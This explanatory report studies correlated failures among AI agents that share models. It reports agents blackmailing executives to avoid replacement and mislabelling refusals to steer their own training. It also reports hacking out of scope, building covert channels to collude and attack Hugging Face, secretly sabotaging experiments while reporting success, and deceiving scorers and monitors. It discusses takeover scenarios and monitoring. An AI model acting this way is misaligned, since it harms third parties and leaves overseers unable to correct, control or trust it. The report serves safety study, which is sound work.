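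In his scenario, these systems spread through companies, police forces and governments. They mostly behave well because doing so lets them keep their positions. Occasionally one fails badly, such as an automated company that disappears with the money. People fix these problems while they are small. But the better they do this, the less likely they are to see a medium-sized failure that might persuade them to accept expensive precautions.

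In Christiano's scenario, society eventually depends on so much automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together in what he calls a "correlated automation failure". The influence-seeking systems then have more to gain from the aftermath of a breakdown than from continuing to behave. He expects the breakdown to start with a shock such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail, which puts more systems in situations unlike their training. Those fail too, while frightened people make mistakes of their own.

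This scenario combines the shared-defect and shared-goal cases. The cascade could happen among systems with no goals of their own, as it did on a small scale among the investment agents in Kohli's simulation. Influence-seeking systems matter most after the cascade, when Christiano thinks people would probably be unable to get rid of them. The systems don't have to communicate, since they can all react to the same shock and its consequences. They don't have to be copies either, though a common weakness would probably make the first wave of failures larger.

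*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Hammond and others, considers groups of agents in general, whether or not they are similar. It distinguishes three kinds of failure:

- *Miscoordination*, in which agents with compatible aims get in one another's way.
- *Conflict* between agents with different aims.
- *Collusion*, in which agents cooperate in ways that people don't want.

Anderson quotes the report's warning that groups could develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual". Anderson also cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents that each accept human correction can form a group that does not. A developer that tests each agent separately could therefore miss a danger that arises only when the agents work together.

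Similarity can make both collusion and miscoordination more likely, since copies are better at matching one another than at choosing differently.

### Misbehaviour without a lasting goal

Developers now distinguish coherent misalignment, in which a model pursues the same unwanted goal in many situations, from context-dependent misalignment, in which it misbehaves only in some. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) concluded that the company's models had no dangerous coherent misaligned goals and only limited context-dependent misalignment.

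Anderson argues that context-dependent misalignment is more dangerous than it sounds, because it can appear in many instances at once. For example, an agent might be so intent on scoring well that it cheats when it gets stuck on a test. Other copies stuck on the same test are likely to cheat too, even if none of them would do anything similar elsewhere.

He describes two ways in which a large group of agents might suddenly become misaligned. Agents could spread misaligned ideas or behaviour through messages. The change could also have a common cause, if many agents encounter the same trigger in a shared environment, such as a popular website or a company-wide codebase.

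Ordinary testing could easily miss such a trigger. Suppose a model misbehaves when it reads a kind of file that turns up in one task in 10,000. A developer who tests the model on 1,000 random tasks has a 90% chance of never seeing the problem. If someone then adds such a file to a project where 5,000 copies are working, all of them could misbehave within the hour. An earlier investigation could have correctly found that the model had no lasting harmful goal.

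Anderson therefore thinks such evidence is not enough for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use. He also recommends always monitoring an agent with a different model, ideally one from a different family. He accepts that these failures are less dangerous than a group of AIs secretly planning together, but believes developers underestimate them.

The argument is stronger for copies of one model than for models from different developers. Anderson notes that how much failures should overlap between instances and between models depends on why they happen, which remains unclear. Evidence that misbehavior spreads between agents is also limited. In the Hugging Face attack, agents probably found the message board they used to cooperate only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. The messages may have done more to encourage agents that were already misbehaving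 than to corrupt well-behaved ones.

It is also uncertain how far such a failure could go. Anderson thinks it could threaten humanity if very strong goal-driven behaviour continues to appear in particular situations. But agents without a lasting goal might stop once the situation changes, and people might end the episode by removing the trigger. Ending it would be harder if the agents had already left instructions or files that recreated the situation for other agents.

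Anderson suggests that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. An agent with a modest aim can often achieve it alone, while one with an ambitious aim needs to recruit others. Groups that survive attempts to remove them will also tend to be the most persistent. He calls the evidence from the Hugging Face attack mixed, because the agents looked for help after getting stuck but kept to the modest aim of getting the answers to their test.

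### Do different developers' models misbehave alike?

In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers in fictional companies. Each model managed a company's email and had instructions to serve American interests. In the first version, the model learned that an executive would replace it that day with a system that had opposite aims, and that he was having an affair. In the second, the new system had the same aims and the model was given no special goal. In the third, the model was safe from replacement but disagreed with the company's new direction, and a supposed rival asked it for secret military blueprints. The researchers ran each version 100 times per model. These are the results for nine of the models.

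| Model | Blackmail, with goal conflict and replacement | Blackmail, with replacement only | Leaked blueprints, with goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |
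| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

Models from every developer did misbehave in similar ways. All 16 leaked the blueprints at least sometimes, and 15 attempted blackmail in the first version. The remaining one, Llama 4 Maverick, attempted it in 12% of runs after a small addition to the prompt. When the researchers removed both the threat and the goal conflict, no model attempted blackmail, and Llama leaked in a single run, so the misbehaviour depended on context.

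But the differences were just as large. GPT-4.1 attempted blackmail in 80% of runs in the first version and none in the second, while Claude Opus 4's rate barely changed. Models from the same developer also varied widely. Claude Sonnet 3.6 leaked the blueprints in every run, but its successor, Sonnet 3.7, did so in only 4%. Even with the same weights, results depended on the instructions. Claude Opus 4 leaked between 2% and 84% of the time, depending on which of eight goals it was given.

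The researchers also designed the scenarios to produce this behaviour by making harmful action look like the only way to succeed, which pushed different models towards the same act. They developed the scenarios by testing Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 4, so other models might behave worse in scenarios built around their own weaknesses. Some models may also have recognised that they were being tested. In a variant that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, the model attempted blackmail in 55% of runs where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it stated that it was being tested.

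All these models are now old. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested newer ones in four simulations:

- *Sabotage.* An AI company's research agent has objected to an experiment that would remove part of another model's capacity for introspection. Does it secretly interfere?
- *Fraud.* A founder who is closing his company asks an agent for help. Does it alter records that could expose him, such as a $35,000 payment to himself?
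- *Leaking.* An agent finds evidence that its company has published a false safety claim, and managers tell it to drop the matter. Does it send confidential information outside the company?
- *Labelling.* A model has to record whether another AI obeyed its operator. The AI had refused on ethical grounds, and the correct label will help to train away such refusals. Does the model give the wrong label?

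Each model had 20 runs in each of the first three simulations and 90 in the last. The table shows how often seven of the models misbehaved.

| Model | Secret sabotage | Altered records | Leaked information | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 82% |
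| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 12% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 14% |

No model did worst on everything, and leaking was rare in all of them. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro often secretly sabotaged the experiment, such as by replacing the necessary data with zeros and reporting that the run had succeeded. Most models from other developers altered the founder's records more often than the Claude models did, but the Claude models gave far more wrong labels.

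Lynch and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank models. Twenty runs per model are too few to separate models with similar results, but a gap as large as 20 to 1 is very unlikely to be due to chance. They also found each scenario by searching for failures in particular models. The labelling test used only refusals by Claude Sonnet 4.6, on subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, which may exaggerate the gap between Claude and the others. But they developed much of the fraud scenario by testing Claude Opus 4.5, so the choice of scenario doesn't easily explain why that model altered records in only two of its 20 runs.

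In the sabotage scenario, all 12 models tested sometimes interfered without permission but told the team. Each did this in two to 13 of its 20 runs. Models from different developers may therefore share a readiness to override instructions that seem wrong, while differing greatly in whether they hide it. This difference matters for safety because people can reverse an open intervention much more easily than a secret one.

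The 2026 work also shows how hard it can be to tell whether a correction has worked. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on its original blackmail tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, normally never attempts blackmail in that scenario. But when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, it attempted blackmail about 7% of the time. A correction applied to every copy may leave the same weakness in all of them.

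The labelling results are the most worrying for using AIs to check one another. When Lynch and colleagues reversed the consequence of a wrong label, so that it would help to train away refusals, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3%. The model had evidently been choosing labels partly for their effect on training. Defining obedience more strictly greatly reduced the errors. Letting the models decline also helped, but several Claude models still gave wrong labels in up to 27% of cases.

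Lynch and colleagues warn that a research agent could sabotage work it objects to and a judge with the same objection could fail to report it. In their tests, the two failures came from different developers' models. Gemini 3.1 Pro committed the sabotage but labelled refusals accurately, while Claude models mislabelled refusals but did not commit secret sabotage. A laboratory that used Claude to check Gemini for variety might therefore get both failures, though the tests did not include that combination. Before relying on a second model, a laboratory should check that it reports the misbehaviour the first is prone to, even when the second has a reason to approve of it.

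## What have real incidents shown?

It is harder to tell why agents acted alike in a real incident than in an experiment, where researchers can isolate agents or swap their models. In the incidents of summer 2026, agents with the same or similar models and training worked on similar tasks and could often contact one another, so any of these factors could explain their similar behavior. The order of events, and the differences between agents that misbehaved and those that didn't, still give some evidence about the causes.

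### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must attack a program through a specific flaw. OpenAI meant the tens of thousands of agents it launched to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave messages for one another in a software service they shared. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. The attackers took control of parts of the company's production systems and downloaded private code.

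These counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems, and its investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They concluded that most of the attackers wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI emphasizes the search for answers more. The two motives overlapped. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records.

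How uniform the agents seem depends on which agents one counts.

| Group | Size | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All agents launched | Tens of thousands | At most about 3.5%, if there were at least 20,000 |
| Agents that used the board | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| Agents active on the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | Over 90% |

Much of the difference between the last two rows is probably due to timing, because some agents had finished before the attack began. METR's records cover only agents that used the board. The others may have solved their tasks, given up, cheated alone or never found the board.

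About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Most of the agents launched may also have run on the internal model, so the 95% figure doesn't show that it was more prone to misbehave.

### The task, the training or the other agents?

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and many of these may be impossible. They made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Agents with the same weights evidently behaved very differently depending on whether they could do what OpenAI had asked. Time may be part of the reason, since agents that worked for longer were more likely to use the board.

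Contact between agents can't explain how the board began. Agents had built similar boards in May and June, but OpenAI says it erased the remaining messages on 6 July, when it replaced the shared service. The next agents started on the evening of 7 July, and within about 20 hours some were communicating again by a different method. Later that day another agent, unaware of them, started what became the main board. If no earlier messages had survived, the cause must lie in the model, training and situation these agents shared.

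Training is a strong candidate for the cause. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to other agents and exchange messages through an official tool. It believes the models generalised from this to improvising their own channels, and that training sometimes rewarded them for doing so. During one of the training runs behind the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication hardly changed, but serious cases rose sharply. The internal model was also trained while the earlier boards existed. The behaviour began as contact between a few agents in May, but by July training may have built the habit into the weights that every copy shared, giving it a common cause.

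It is less clear whether training also taught the agents to obey one another. Anderson writes that OpenAI believes training agents to work under an orchestrator was an important reason they deferred to other agents. A researcher suggested to METR that training in collaboration could explain why agents accepted assignments from the board, but METR did not investigate this.

Once the board existed, agents invented the same things separately and also copied one another. On 9 July one agent created a personal mailbox because the main list of messages had become too long, but nobody used it. About five hours later a second agent created one for the same reason, apparently without knowing of the first, and others copied the second agent. METR also noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too terse to make sense on their own, and suggests this was because the agents were copies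 of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

The attack itself depended heavily on contact between the agents. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part when one confirmed that it had found a first working way into Hugging Face. The share then rose rapidly to over 90%. Without that news, most would presumably have continued with other projects. But the shared model could still explain why so many responded in the same way. One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was out of scope, then continued anyway, giving as its reason "task impossible, peers doing it". Separating the effect of contact from that of the shared model would require putting another developer's agents on the same board and seeing whether they joined as readily.

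The agents also shared a false belief. They had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and thought the scorer would check how they got their answers and disqualify them. OpenAI had no such check. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any of their tasks, and they could have submitted their answers and received full marks. Instead, they spent days trying to deceive the scorer, and attacked another company in the process. The common cause may have been the paper, the way the model read it, or both. Newcomers then picked up the belief from the board.

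Agents did correct one another about things they could observe. One agent predicted when their virtual machines would next restart, and others soon showed that the prediction was wrong. The scorer was much harder to observe, because it ran only after an agent had submitted its work and stopped.

Very few agents resisted. METR found one that refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious. Automated searches of the records found between three and six that considered alerting people, but none did. Contact with other agents occasionally encouraged restraint. One agent asked the board whether it should email a real researcher for access to data, then dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be manipulation.

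### Warnings and missing safeguards

OpenAI had several warnings. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an earlier message board, but they decided the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the shared service and took it down. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. Shah had predicted lesser warnings of this kind, but they didn't prevent a larger failure. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July. The repair changed the agents' environment but not the model's weights, so the behaviour's return was unsurprising.

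The agents also lacked safeguards that OpenAI's customers normally have. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking. The agents also ran without the usual product instructions and the second model that can review risky actions before an agent takes them. In OpenAI's later experiments, the usual scaffold and instructions reduced the tendency to attack out-of-scope systems by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records OpenAI tested.

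The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often commercial agents misbehave. The experiments also suggest that the layers above the model matter a lot. However, the results are preliminary and come from a company with an interest in reassuring its customers. A misbehavior rate 100 times lower also may not mean 100 times less damage, because one agent's discovery was enough to draw in hundreds of others.

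The records in METR's investigation were far too long to read in six days, so METR used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. These agents often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an attacker had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a routine test, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no sign that Sol had lied, but isn't confident that it would have noticed a lie. It did not compare Sol with another developer's model, so the shared model may not be the reason for the leniency.

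### Seven models, one hacking challenge

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge in which agents from seven models had to break into a simulated network. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused.

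Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run. AISI tested some models much more than others, so these counts depend partly on how many runs each model had.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The share of runs with misbehavior was still about seven times as high for Mythos 5 as for Sol. If the runs had been independent and the two models equally prone to misbehave, the chance of a gap this large in that direction would have been only about 2%. But the runs were not independent, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort that began with a single Mythos 5 agent. That agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and instructions for reusing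 its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Nine runs with one origin are much weaker evidence about a model than nine separate decisions to misbehave. The five other models had fewer than nine runs each on average, too few to show that any of them is safer than Sol.

Something similar happened at OpenAI on 19 July, when agents running on a different internal model found material the earlier agents had left behind. They used it to regain administrator access to the shared service. In both cases, behaviour spread between agents that didn't need to be running at the same time, and at OpenAI it also spread from one model to another.

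### When the test is what agents share

In these incidents, models from OpenAI and Anthropic both persisted with hacking tasks by unauthorised means and left messages for other agents. Similar training could explain this, so the incidents may not show that the models have the same dangerous tendencies. Anderson thinks that Anthropic probably also trains agents to work under other agents, and says that confirming this would help to establish how readily such behaviour emerges from different kinds of training.

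But the tests were also similar, since both organisations gave agents very hard hacking tasks and switched off the filters against dangerous hacking. ExploitGym contained tasks that were probably impossible, and some of AISI's instructions wrongly led agents to believe that they couldn't succeed within the rules. AISI notes that these mistakes don't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI doesn't yet know how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

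A shared evaluator can make models look more alike than they are. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later described incidents involving AISI and Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, as separate from the Hugging Face attack. Separate incidents can still have a common cause, such as a mistake in how an evaluator sets up its tests. Suppose an evaluator mistakenly tells agents from four developers that a real company's website is part of a simulation. All four might attack it, and the public would read about four dangerous models even though one setup mistake had caused all the attacks. Giving the same models the same task in a correctly configured environment would test this explanation.

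One evaluator's mistakes are unlikely to explain every case, though. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Outages and faulty updates

A supplier's technical fault can affect many products at once, even when no agent misbehaves. On 10 June 2025, a routine update to OpenAI's servers disrupted ChatGPT for much of the day, along with the API that other companies use to access OpenAI's models.

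Faults that make answers worse are harder to notice. In September 2025 Anthropic disclosed that three faults in the systems that run Claude had intermittently degraded its answers over several weeks. In the worst hour, one of them affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic said it had at first struggled to distinguish users' complaints from the usual variation in feedback. A company whose product ran on Claude could easily have blamed its own instructions or code.

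These cases show the effects of a shared supplier more than those of shared training, because neither fault was in a model's weights. They still suggest how long people might take to recognise a flaw in a shared model.

### Agents that did nothing

METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and allow deeper investigation of the most serious ones, preferably by independent researchers. But a list of incidents can't show how common they are, and companies rarely report on agents that had an opportunity to misbehave and didn't. Suppose two developers each report ten incidents, but the first had 1,000 agents stuck on impossible tasks and the second had 100,000. The first developer's agents misbehaved 100 times as often, although the reports look the same. AISI's results are more informative than most because AISI published the number of runs for the two models that misbehaved.

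An incident also can't show what the same agents would have done alone. Researchers could test how much contact between agents contributed to the Hugging Face attack by giving copies of the internal model the same impossible tasks, with and without a message board. METR didn't have access to the model to run such an experiment. OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it, and says its own researchers can't use it either.

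## What would make agents more independent, and at what cost?

A firm that pays for several opinions needs to know how much each one adds. If it averages its agents' estimates, such as forecasts or credit scores, it can use the formula by which millions of agents in the simulated stock market amounted to about two independent investors. When n agents have errors of the same typical size, with a correlation of r between any two, their average is as precise as the average of this many independent agents:

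effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

Averaging n independent errors divides their variance by n. If each pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the average is 1 + (n − 1)r times larger, so the effective number of independent errors is n divided by that factor.

Ten agents with a correlation of 0.78, roughly what Spiro reported for three models' forecasts, are equivalent to about 1.2 independent agents. With a correlation of 0.3, they are equivalent to about 2.7. Adding more agents cannot raise these figures above 1/r, where r is the correlation, so the limits are about 1.3 and 3.3.

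The formula assumes every agent has equal weight. Nine identical copies of one model and one unrelated model are equivalent to only 1.2 independent agents if the firm averages all ten answers. If it counts the nine copies as one answer and averages that with the tenth, the ten agents are equivalent to two. A firm that polls its agents should therefore give each model equal weight, however many agents run on it.

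The effective number also doesn't give the chance that every agent fails, which, as with the invoice checkers, depends on more than the correlation between pairs. Suppose each of ten agents misses 10% of faults, with a correlation of 0.3 between any two, so the effective number is 2.7. If the agents all give the same result on 30% of faults and act independently on the rest, 3% of faults get past all ten. If the chance of a miss instead varies smoothly from fault to fault (following a beta distribution), only about 0.2% do.

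Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven developers on four tasks. Three tasks had labels from 100 people per question, and the fourth asked which of two chatbot answers was better.

| Task | Majority of nine models | Best single model | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (first set) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.18 |
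| The same question, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.35 |
| Which explanation fits a story better? | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.48 |
| Which chatbot answer is better? | 92.7% | 95.5% | 1.99 |

On the first task, the models were wrong 9% of the time even when all nine agreed, where "wrong" means that they disagreed with most of the 100 people. Some of the questions were ambiguous, but the effective number was still only 2.67 on questions where at least 80% of the people agreed.

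Comparing the panel with the best model is slightly unfair, because a firm may not know in advance which model is best. The panel beat the average model by about 4.5 percentage points on the first task. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) uses the same formula for panels of judges, along with an alternative that allows some pairs of judges to be more alike than others.

### Programs written separately

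Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program from the same specification. All the versions run at once, and the system uses the output that most of them produce. The system should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested that assumption with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Every program had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran each one on a million more.

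The programs were very good individually. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as would be expected if they had failed independently at their separate rates. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests. Students at both universities had made some of the same mistakes. For example, each program had to recognise three points on a straight line, and some students checked for an angle of 0° but forgot 180°.

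These programmers had errors in common, so shared errors don't require a shared model. Knight and Leveson's calculation also treated every test as equally likely to make a given program fail, so the excess of coincident failures includes the effect of hard tests. They suggested that parts of the problem were harder, or that the students had common misconceptions. Supporters of the method disputed their work, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had claimed only that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

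In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They combined five scaffolds, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the first 200 tests. On the million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake. They needed the smallest circle containing three points, but used the circle through all three, which is sometimes larger.

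Majority voting still reduced the average number of failed tests from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very poor program that caused more than half of all the individual failures. Voting worked much less well against the shared mistake. Groups that had any failures averaged about 416, with a maximum of 419, which suggests that nearly all of them included at least two programs with the same error.

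Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for a wider range of problems, 224 in all, written in the style of programming competitions. They calculated how much majority voting would improve reliability if the models failed independently, and how much of that improvement it actually achieved.

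| How the five programs were chosen | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|
| All from one model | 24% |
| From at least two models | 44% |
| All from one style of prompt | 42% |
| From at least two styles of prompt | 44% |

Changing the model mattered much more than changing the prompt, even though one prompt asked for unconventional solutions. The calculation assumes that all tests of a program are equally hard, so the missing gain isn't entirely due to similarity between the models.

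### Sampling, prompts and personas

The easiest remedy is to ask the same model several times and take the most common answer. This helps when the model is only occasionally wrong. If it answers a question correctly 70% of the time, a majority of three answers will be right about 78% of the time, but if it is correct only 30% of the time, the majority will be right about 22% of the time. Repeated sampling makes the model's most frequent answer more likely to be chosen, so it can't correct an error the model makes consistently.

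Changing the prompt or the temperature also does little to make the models more independent. When Kohli reworded the question, reversed the order of the possible answers or raised the temperature, the nine models' effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

Kohli didn't test personas, but in the experiments described earlier they made book reviews and choices of city or colour somewhat more varied, though the models' answers still varied less than people's. Personas may help a firm brainstorm, but telling a copy to act as a sceptical accountant is unlikely to give it knowledge that the original lacks. These methods need little besides computing time, but a firm that relies on them may overestimate its protection.

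### Different information

Agents can also fail together because they read the same mistake. In *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*, Zinner (2026) tested whether eight AI systems, some of which may have used related models, could find and repair an error in the records they were given. In one condition all eight received the same error, and in the other each received an error drawn separately from the same pool.

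| | Separate errors | Same error |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 59.2% | 59.9% |
| All eight systems failed | 4.6% | 7.0% |
| At least half failed | 69.7% | 69.0% |

A firm that monitored only average accuracy would have noticed almost no change, even though the number of records that nobody repaired rose from 77 to 117 out of 1,677. The result is tentative. The study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and its result did not meet the study's own rule for confirming a finding, partly because the analysis weighted the tasks differently from the plan. The slight fall in the last row shows that the common error did not make every kind of group failure more frequent.

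A firm can often give its agents different information, because it controls what each one sees. One agent could check an invoice against the purchase order while another checks it against the warehouse's delivery record. But the sources must be separate. If the warehouse copied its record from the invoice, the second check adds nothing.

The same applies to instructions. Knight and Leveson describe earlier projects that gave programmers different specifications. In one, the same person wrote all the specifications, in three specification languages, so a single misunderstanding could have entered all of them. A firm that wants two independent checks should have two people write the instructions separately. It will have to pay for the extra work and decide what to do when the two sets conflict.

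Agents should also record their answers before they read one another's. Otherwise they may all adopt the first plausible view and waste the information each holds separately, as Anthropic's groups of four agents often did.

### Models from different developers

Buying from several developers helps, but less than you might expect from the number of developers. In Kohli's first task, errors correlated at 0.44 on average between models from the same developer and at 0.39 between models from different ones. The three most similar pairs all came from different developers. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven families, the effective number fell from 2.18 to 1.93, partly because there were fewer models and partly because the best ones made more similar errors.

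Ron and colleagues found a similarly small benefit in programming. When both programs in a pair failed at least one test, they failed exactly the same tests in 65% of pairs from the same scaffold and 55% of pairs from different scaffolds. Nogueira and colleagues found much larger differences between particular pairs of models, so a firm should choose a second model by testing which of the first model's mistakes it catches.

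Comparing models' outputs is not enough to show that the models are independent. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, programs from different models looked less alike than programs from the same model, but they still failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

A second supplier also brings a second contract, another security review and more testing whenever either model changes. The second model may be worse, too. For six of the nine models in Kohli's panel, removing that model alone made the panel more accurate.

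### Different training

Changing the model's training is more fundamental but also harder. *Monoculture Robust Learning* examines mathematically how well a developer can use a single dataset to train several models that are each accurate but rarely all misclassify the same case. How well this can work depends on why the errors occur.

Some errors come from missing data. Suppose qualified applicants from a certain background make up 0.1% of a population, and a developer trains hiring models on 1,000 randomly chosen people. The data have a 37% chance of including nobody from this group. If so, nothing in the data distinguishes these applicants from unqualified ones, and training more models on the same data won't reliably help. The developer would need about 4,600 people to reduce the chance of missing the group to 1%, and about 6,900 to reduce it to 0.1%.

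Other errors come from chance during training, such as the random starting weights. These are easier to fix, because the developer can train again with a new random seed. The paper proves that this works for a learning method that is "replicable", meaning that with the seed held fixed, it usually gives the same prediction whichever sample of data it learns from. Let q be the chance that one model gets a particular case wrong, and let ρ be a limit on how often two samples lead to different predictions with the same seed. If q is below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible datasets,

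chance that all k models are wrong ≤ (2q + √ρ)^k.

If q is 5% and ρ is 1%, three models all get the case wrong at most 0.8% of the time, for at least 90% of datasets. Consistency helps to produce variety because, when a method barely depends on the sample, most of its variation must come from the seed, which the developer can change.

But replicable methods need a lot of data. The paper finds that splitting the data and training each model on a different part is usually more efficient. The models' errors on any given case are then independent, but each model learns from less data and may be less accurate. The developer of a large language model would also have to pay for several full training runs. Even then, two halves of the web could contain the same false claim.

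A common base model limits how independent later training can make agents. Suppose half of base models lead to a 2% error rate on a certain kind of case after fine-tuning, and the other half lead to 18%, for an average of 10%. If two vendors fine-tune different base models independently, both will be wrong on 1% of these cases. If they fine-tune the same one, both will be wrong on 1.64%. With five vendors, all five are about nine times as likely to be wrong on the same case if they use the same base model.

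These results concern programs that sort cases into two categories, and the paper doesn't test language models. There is also little direct evidence about how much different training objectives would reduce shared mistakes. Objectives can clearly change behaviour, as in the tests where Gemini secretly sabotaged an experiment and Claude models gave false labels, but models that misbehave in different ways are not necessarily better than models that misbehave in the same way.

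### Random choices and ordinary checks

Agents that compete for the same thing can become less alike by choosing at random. Suppose 20 employers use the same model, and an applicant falls just below the cutoff at all of them. If each employer independently gave such applicants a 10% chance of an interview, this applicant would have an 88% chance of getting at least one. But employers would sometimes interview people they had ranked lower. Ordinary software should make the random choice, because copies of a model often give the same answer when asked to pick at random.

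Random checks can find mistakes that the agents share, although randomness doesn't help decide whether a particular invoice is genuine. If a person checks a random 2% of the invoices that all the agents approved, the firm will catch about 2% of the forgeries that got through, assuming the person recognises them. The firm can also use the sample to estimate how many forgeries it missed.

Checks that don't use a language model are the clearest way to avoid depending on a shared substrate. A simple program can confirm that a supplier's bank account matches the one on file, however convincing the letterhead looks. Such checks work only for rules that someone can state precisely, and a programmer can misread an ambiguous rule just as an agent can. People can assess a wider range of problems, but they are slow, and the 1986 experiment shows that they too make the same mistakes as one another.

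A firm can also halt an action when its agents disagree, instead of settling the disagreement by vote. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and switched the signals to red when their results differed. A firm could similarly hold a payment when two agents disagree. Only faults that both agents miss would then get through, but the firm would have to investigate more false alarms.

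### Who has a reason to pay for variety?

Competition sometimes rewards firms for being different. In 2024 Manish Raghavan argued that it pushes producers who use generative AI towards more varied models, because a firm with an original product doesn't have to share its customers. But a firm gains by switching only if the less popular product would bring it more customers than its share of the popular one. Suppose two firms both sell product A. If 60 customers want A and 40 want B, each firm gets 30, so either would gain by switching to B. If 80 want A and 20 want B, each gets 40, so both do better to stay with A.

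Raghavan also argued that the model that performs best alone may not be the best one to use against rivals. He tested the theory by having language models play Scattergories, a word game that rewards correct answers nobody else gives.

Competition gives firms much less reason to avoid shared mistakes. An accounting firm that misses a forged invoice is no worse off because its rivals miss similar ones, but an insurer that covers all the firms is worse off. A bank also doesn't bear the full cost if its agents help trigger a run on other banks. In such cases, insurers or regulators may have to give firms an incentive to avoid shared mistakes.

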